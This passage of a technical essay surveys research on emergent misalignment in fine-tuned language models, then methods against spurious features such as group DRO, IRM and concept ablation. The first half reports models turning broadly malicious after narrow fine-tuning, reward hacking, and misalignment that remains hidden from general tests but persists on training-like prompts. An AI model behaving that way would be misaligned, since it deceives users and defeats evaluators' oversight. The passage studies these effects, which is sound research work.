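| Smallest | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Shared direction only | (0, 0.33) | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Medical direction only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The smallest update changes answers on other subjects 90% as much as medical answers. A strong penalty on changes outside medicine forces *b* towards zero, which triples the norm of the update. As in the earlier model, reducing the larger strength from 3 to 1/3 reverses the preference, and the smallest update then shifts other answers by only 0.1. Which solution needs the smaller update therefore depends on which directions the model already has and how strongly they affect its answers.

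### Whether the norm is the cause

The comparison is consistent with a preference for small weights, but it doesn't show that this preference causes emergent misalignment. Explicit weight decay is probably too weak to explain the result, because at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is common in this research, a decay of 0.1 shrinks the weights by only about 0.04% over 400 steps. A preference for a small update would have to come mostly from gradient descent, which starts at the original weights and tends to find a nearby solution.

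Learning speed could produce the same outcome. In the example, the gradient for the shared direction is three times as large as the gradient for the medical one, so the model also learns the shared direction faster. Comparing the norms of finished solutions cannot show whether the outcome is due to a preference for small norms or to learning speed.

The comparisons of loss and stability are not fully independent evidence either. The narrow solution was trained with an additional penalty, which alone could have raised its loss on the medical advice. If the perturbations are proportional to the size of the update, they also disturb the narrow solution more, because its update is larger.

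Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for less harmful solutions by changing the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and tested it on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. Runs with lower training loss were generally less aligned. When a run had both lower loss and better alignment than another, its alignment score was at most 1.5 points higher out of 100. This supports the idea that the general solution is easy to reach, but they did not measure whether that solution had a smaller norm.

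*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) challenges the norm explanation more directly. It compares full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains added low-rank matrices. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, at a rate above 20%.

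They argue that the persona provides a shortcut to a lower training loss when the update has too little capacity to learn the insecure code separately. With more capacity, the shortcut is unnecessary. They also tried penalizing the squared distance from the original weights. They concluded that the norm of the update was not the deciding variable, and point instead to capacity and to how distant the training data are in the model's internal representation.

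This result does not rule out every explanation based on norms, because restricting the rank changes which updates are possible. The narrow solution might need a smaller update than the general one under full fine-tuning but a larger one under LoRA. Training both solutions with both methods and comparing their norms would test this. Drake and Eberstadt also studied only one model family, used a single seed for some results and gave the two methods different learning rates.

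Similar behaviour can appear without any change to the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models eight examples of bad advice in the prompt and then asked unrelated questions. With financial advice, 32.4% of scored answers were misaligned when the examples appeared as the assistant's previous answers, compared with 0.7% when the same text appeared as documents. Sports advice gave similar results. A preference for small weight updates cannot explain this difference, although prompting and fine-tuning may work through different mechanisms.

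### The contribution of pretraining

The persona selection model is one explanation for both cases. As *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes it, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many kinds of character, and later training reinforces the traits that fit its examples. Training on many answers that give bad advice could then make the network more likely to simulate a malicious character on every subject. The persona selection model does not predict how coherent this character will be.

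Nadaf looked for activation differences shared across topics in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it on bad advice. He had the model process identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences from four unrelated topics had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. Adding the shared structure to the model's activations raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%, while adding a random vector had no effect. Removing it throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment, but also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained on.

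The curvature of a loss based on the model's behaviour was about seven times as large along a related set of directions in the weights as along random directions. Small changes along these directions can therefore have large effects, as with the strong shared direction in the example. But Nadaf constructed the set from the updates of models that were already misaligned, so the result is not independent evidence that pretraining made the general solution reachable with small weight changes. The original model had also already received instruction training, so it is unclear when the persona structure formed.

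Experiments that change the associations a model learns provide more direct evidence. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes 2025 work on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In that work, training on documents that separated reward hacking from the idea of bad behaviour eliminated emergent misalignment. The same narrow behaviour can therefore generalize differently depending on what the model already associates with it.

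### Replications and competing explanations

The effect has appeared in several model families, but some of the original findings have not replicated in every setting. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and, separately, on the same code with an educational purpose. The insecure code produced between 1.8% and 5.2% misaligned answers, and the educational version between 4.5% and 8.0%. The educational version was the original control and should have produced fewer. A measure based on the first training step differed slightly in the expected direction, so the purpose of the code had some effect on the gradients even though this was not visible in the answers.

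Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced misalignment in the same model by training it on risky financial advice. Training on only 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse it, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. Sudden changes in the direction of the weight updates, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

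The format of the training data matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while preserving the content. Misalignment fell by about half on average, and the advice format produced more of it than the code format. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written documents did not reliably induce emergent misalignment, whereas synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The persona account can explain this if only the assistant's own answers provide evidence about its character. Alternatively, models may generalize more strongly to questions that resemble their training data.

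Li and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They measured how far each test question was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of datasets and models, including Qwen, Gemma and Olmo, misalignment fell as this distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation is this strong partly because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest result. For the three advice datasets, more open-ended questions were also closer to the training data.

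They also found evidence against a single direction for misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found after training on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. Nadaf had found that misaligned models shared almost the same direction, but his three models had all been trained on advice.

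When Li and colleagues instead instructed the original models to act maliciously, misalignment was not consistently related to distance. Fine-tuning therefore does not just activate the same general persona for every question. It could still strengthen a persona more on questions that resemble the training data, so the distance result does not rule out the persona explanation.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. Drake and Eberstadt also found a large movement back towards the original pretrained model, but it was not specific to misalignment. Erosion may still contribute. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on human-written chemistry answers and found that even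 the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted caused more.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. This damage could occur alongside a shift towards a malicious character, and it would be hard to tell the two apart using only the overall rate of bad answers.

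A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to general questions can also still give them when prompts resemble its training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which diluting the bad data, or fine-tuning on benign examples afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training context.

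## Supplying the missing information

When two rules fit the training data equally well, no penalty, optimizer or architecture can favour the core feature in every case. General regularizers can still help with particular tasks, as correctly placed dropout did with long texts. But a method that reliably favours the core feature needs information that the training inputs and labels lack. For example, refitting the last layer works when someone has collected images in which the background no longer predicts the label.

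### Group labels

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) needs a label that assigns each training example to a group. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used the four combinations of bird and background, and trained the network to minimize the average loss of whichever group had the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here n_g is the number of examples in group *g*. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the network on the weighted loss. Even a small group, such as the waterbirds in forests, can therefore strongly influence training.

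Minimizing the highest group loss instead of the average loss did not consistently help by itself. A large network can memorize every training example, which brings the loss of every group close to zero. Both objectives are then near their minimum, so the group labels have little effect on the solution. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with either objective, although on Waterbirds it rose from 60.0% to 76.9%.

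Group DRO did better on both datasets when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly. They did this either with a strong L2 penalty (1.0 on Waterbirds, 10,000 times the usual strength) or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds.

| Regularization | Ordinary training, training set | Ordinary training, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
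|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

The strong penalty lowered the test result of ordinary training by almost 39 points and raised that of group DRO by almost 8. The penalty keeps the network from memorizing exceptions, so it gets some training examples wrong. Ordinary training leaves these errors in the smallest groups, where they raise the average loss least. Group DRO can't do that because it minimizes the highest group loss, which would then be the neglected group's.

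The earlier two-feature model with a spurious feature of scale 3 shows the same difference. When that feature had the wrong sign in 5% of examples and λ was 1, ordinary training produced a model that misclassified the minority examples. With group DRO and the same penalty, the best weights are (0.5, 0). Putting any weight on the spurious feature would lower one group's loss but raise the other's, and group DRO uses only the higher loss. The output is 0.5 for both groups, which is too small but has the right sign.

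A stronger penalty does not help every network. It did not improve BERT's results on MultiNLI, where early stopping worked better and group DRO reached 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training.

Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the number of training examples in the group. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds in forests and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds over land, so training has to fit the small group more closely. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

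Much of the gain on Waterbirds seems to come from having group labels at all. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling from each group, and 91.4% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, so group DRO's worst-group objective mattered more there.

In each case, the researchers had decided beforehand which feature was spurious and also used group labels to choose among the trained models. Group DRO does not protect against a spurious feature that nobody used to define the groups.

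### Several training environments

Environment labels require less knowledge because they only record each example's source, such as a hospital or camera. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) argues that mixing examples from different sources discards useful information about which relations stay the same between sources.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' test case, Colored MNIST, a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is below five. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, then coloured the digits red or green so that the relation between colour and label differed between environments. The table shows how often each feature indicates the right label.

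| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training favours colour over the digit. Group DRO would too if the groups were the environments, because colour is right 80% of the time even in the environment where it is less reliable.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. The practical version minimizes

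$$\sum_e \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left\lVert \nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\right\rVert^2\right)$$

where R^e is the average loss in environment *e*, Φ is the network's output, and *w* is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient is zero when making all outputs slightly larger or smaller would not lower the loss in that environment.

Under the logistic loss, a rule that is right with probability *p* does best with an output of size ln(p/(1−p)). For colour, this is 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second, so no single size is best in both. For the digit, it is 1.10 in both, so an output of that size has zero penalty. By this calculation, a rule based only on the digit has a lower total objective than one based only on colour once λ exceeds about 20.

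The penalty works here because the relation between colour and label varies between the training environments. If colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both, the penalty would have been zero for colour too. For the same reason, splitting a single dataset at random into two "environments" does not help.

A combination of spurious features may stay constant across environments even when each feature varies. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear model, IRM recovers the ideal predictor if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, and otherwise relies on spurious features.

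Suppose there are two spurious features, each with variance 1. Their averages for the positive class are 3 and 1 in one training environment and 1 and 3 in the other, with the signs reversed for the negative class. The sum of the two features averages 4 for the positive class in both environments, so it looks like a stable feature. A classifier that uses only this sum is right 99.8% of the time in training. In a new environment where both averages for the positive class are −1, it is right 8% of the time.

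For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some predictors come very close to minimizing the IRM objective but behave like ordinarily trained ones in environments that differ enough from the training environments. They did not prove that training finds such predictors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that the practical version of IRM can miss simple invariances and do worse than ordinary training in new environments. The practical version is also very sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

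### Comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested how much methods of this kind help in practice. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets with several environments each. In the PACS dataset, for example, the environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the others, and gave every method the same number of random settings.

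"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports results from training 45,900 networks. Ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden environments, while the eight specialized methods, including IRM and group DRO, each averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. The paper's version of ERM also beat the best published results it listed on four datasets, which the paper attributes to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning.

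DomainBed is weaker evidence about spurious features than about unfamiliar images in general. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment clearly changes the relation between image and label. In the others, it mainly changes what the images look like.

More recent comparisons have not overturned the result. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no training objective was significantly better overall than ERM in either of two settings, and that several were significantly worse in one. The closest competitor was ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version of ERM. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a finding that ERM++ outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. But it also proves that, in the case it studies, training that uses information about the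 environments can do better than pooling all the data.

Some newer papers report methods that score higher than ERM. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) claims that its method substantially outperforms every baseline. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS accuracies of 86.4% for a method called SAGM and 83.8% for ERM. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached 85.7% with ERM six years earlier, so much of this gap could reflect how well each group trained its baseline.

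Gains can also shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives 56.4% as the originally reported accuracy on wildlife photographs for IB-ERM, a method that limits how much information the network's features carry. In the paper's own runs, IB-ERM reached 50.3% and ERM 49.0%. On another dataset, OfficeHome, ERM reached 67.1% and IB-ERM 65.6%.

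### Marking the irrelevant parts of an input

A person can also mark the parts of each input that the network should ignore. A method from 2017 called "right for the right reasons" then penalizes the network's sensitivity to those parts:

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The mask *m* is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, and ∇ₓf measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. The last term is an L2 penalty on the weights.

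The gradient at one point can be zero even when a model's output depends on a marked pixel. For example, a ReLU unit that computes max(0, *x* − 0.5) for pixel *x* has zero gradient at *x* = 0 but outputs 0.5 at *x* = 1. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) therefore penalize the largest gradient within a range of values for the marked pixels. Finding this maximum exactly takes too much computation, so they estimate it by sampling randomly, searching for values that give a large gradient, or calculating an upper bound, a version they call Cert-R4.

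The DecoyMNIST dataset contains handwritten digits with a small grey patch in a corner. The shade of the patch indicates the digit in training but is random at test time. Worst-group accuracy was 22.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% with the 2017 method and 94.7% with Cert-R4. On photographs of skin lesions, where about half of the benign cases contain coloured patches, worst-group accuracy was 51.7% with ordinary training, 63.0% with the 2017 method and 78.2% with the random-sampling version.

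Another experiment complicates the result on DecoyMNIST. Ghitu and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay and the share of training images with masks. The accuracy of four methods, including their own version that searches for a bad case, depended on weight decay but not on the share of images with masks. Cert-R4, however, worked without weight decay, was barely affected by adding it, and failed only when no images had masks.

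Weight decay may therefore account for much of the robustness that the four methods seem to get from the masks. The main comparison does not separate the two effects because its ordinary network had no weight decay.

Ghitu and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but the patch's small size could explain it. A digit covers many pixels, so a network can recognize it with a small weight on each, while distinguishing ten shades in a few pixels probably takes larger weights. Weight decay would then favour the digit for the same reason it favoured the feature with nine copies in the earlier ten-input example. On skin images with larger artificial patches, the share of masks did have some effect on most methods, but weight decay was still important.

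Mask quality also mattered. Enlarging the masks did the most harm, because they then covered core features too. Shrinking them had little effect on the new method. Annotators can also mask only the spurious features they notice. Ghitu and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

### Blocking a concept inside the model

Masks are less suited to features with no fixed place in the input, such as the character that a language model adopts. Concept ablation instead removes a chosen direction from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer and *v* is a direction of length 1, the model continues its computation with

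$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

Fine-tuning then cannot reduce the loss by changing the activity along *v* at that layer, so it has to reduce it some other way. The direction can be restored after training.

In the earlier example of a model trained to give bad medical advice, blocking the shared direction leaves only the medical direction, so answers on other subjects do not change. Unlike the KL penalty, this method requires no examples from other subjects. But blocking the medical direction by mistake leaves only the shared one, which changes answers on every subject equally.

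Experiments by Nadaf and by Li and colleagues show similar difficulties in real models. Removing the persona structure in Nadaf's experiment also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have been part of what the task required. Li and colleagues made misalignment worse when they removed a direction found with different training data.

Tools such as sparse autoencoders can suggest what a direction represents, but a person still has to decide whether that concept should affect the model's answers.

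### Training several solutions and choosing one

A designer can train several models that use different features and choose among them later, without deciding in advance which feature is spurious. Shah and colleagues found that the members of an ordinary ensemble all learned the same rule, so ordinary ensembles are unlikely to provide this variety. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee and colleagues instead train classifiers to fit the labelled data but disagree with each other on unlabelled images from the target setting. For Waterbirds without its minority examples, one classifier might rely on the bird and the other on the background.

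The unlabelled images help because they include birds in front of unusual backgrounds, where the two rules give different answers. As in the two-worlds argument, they can't show which rule is right. Lee and colleagues choose between the rules by using a few additional labels or having a person inspect what each classifier responds to.

A few labels can be enough to choose between two classifiers if they come from images on which the classifiers disagree. Suppose two classifiers disagree on every image in a target set, and one of them is right on 90% of these images. A single random label from this set identifies the better classifier with 90% probability, and a majority vote over five labels does so with 99.1% probability.

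This approach can still fail if none of the classifiers uses the core feature. When there are several spurious features, two classifiers can disagree because each relies on a different one.

Tuning a single method involves the same kind of choice, because each setting of λ, weight decay or training time can produce a different solution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing these settings. The table shows their results on Colored MNIST, averaged over the three choices of test environment.

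| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

A rule based only on the digit would score about 75%, so IRM came fairly close when its settings were chosen using the test environment. The other two ways of choosing settings can favour the wrong rule. If colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, a colour rule scores 85% on held-out examples from them, compared with 75% for a digit rule. The colour rule also scores higher if one whole environment is held out, and that leaves IRM only one environment to train on, with no other to compare it to.

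On the other six datasets, IRM scored an average of 1.8 points lower than ERM, even when both methods' settings were chosen using test examples. Its advantage was therefore specific to Colored MNIST, which was designed for the problem IRM addresses.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider tuning on the test environment a valid way to compare methods, and recommend that every method come with its own rule for choosing settings. When they did tune this way, they limited the test data's influence by allowing only 20 settings per method and no early stopping. Choosing one of 20 settings conveys at most 4.3 bits of information about a test environment, yet it raised IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST by 18 points.
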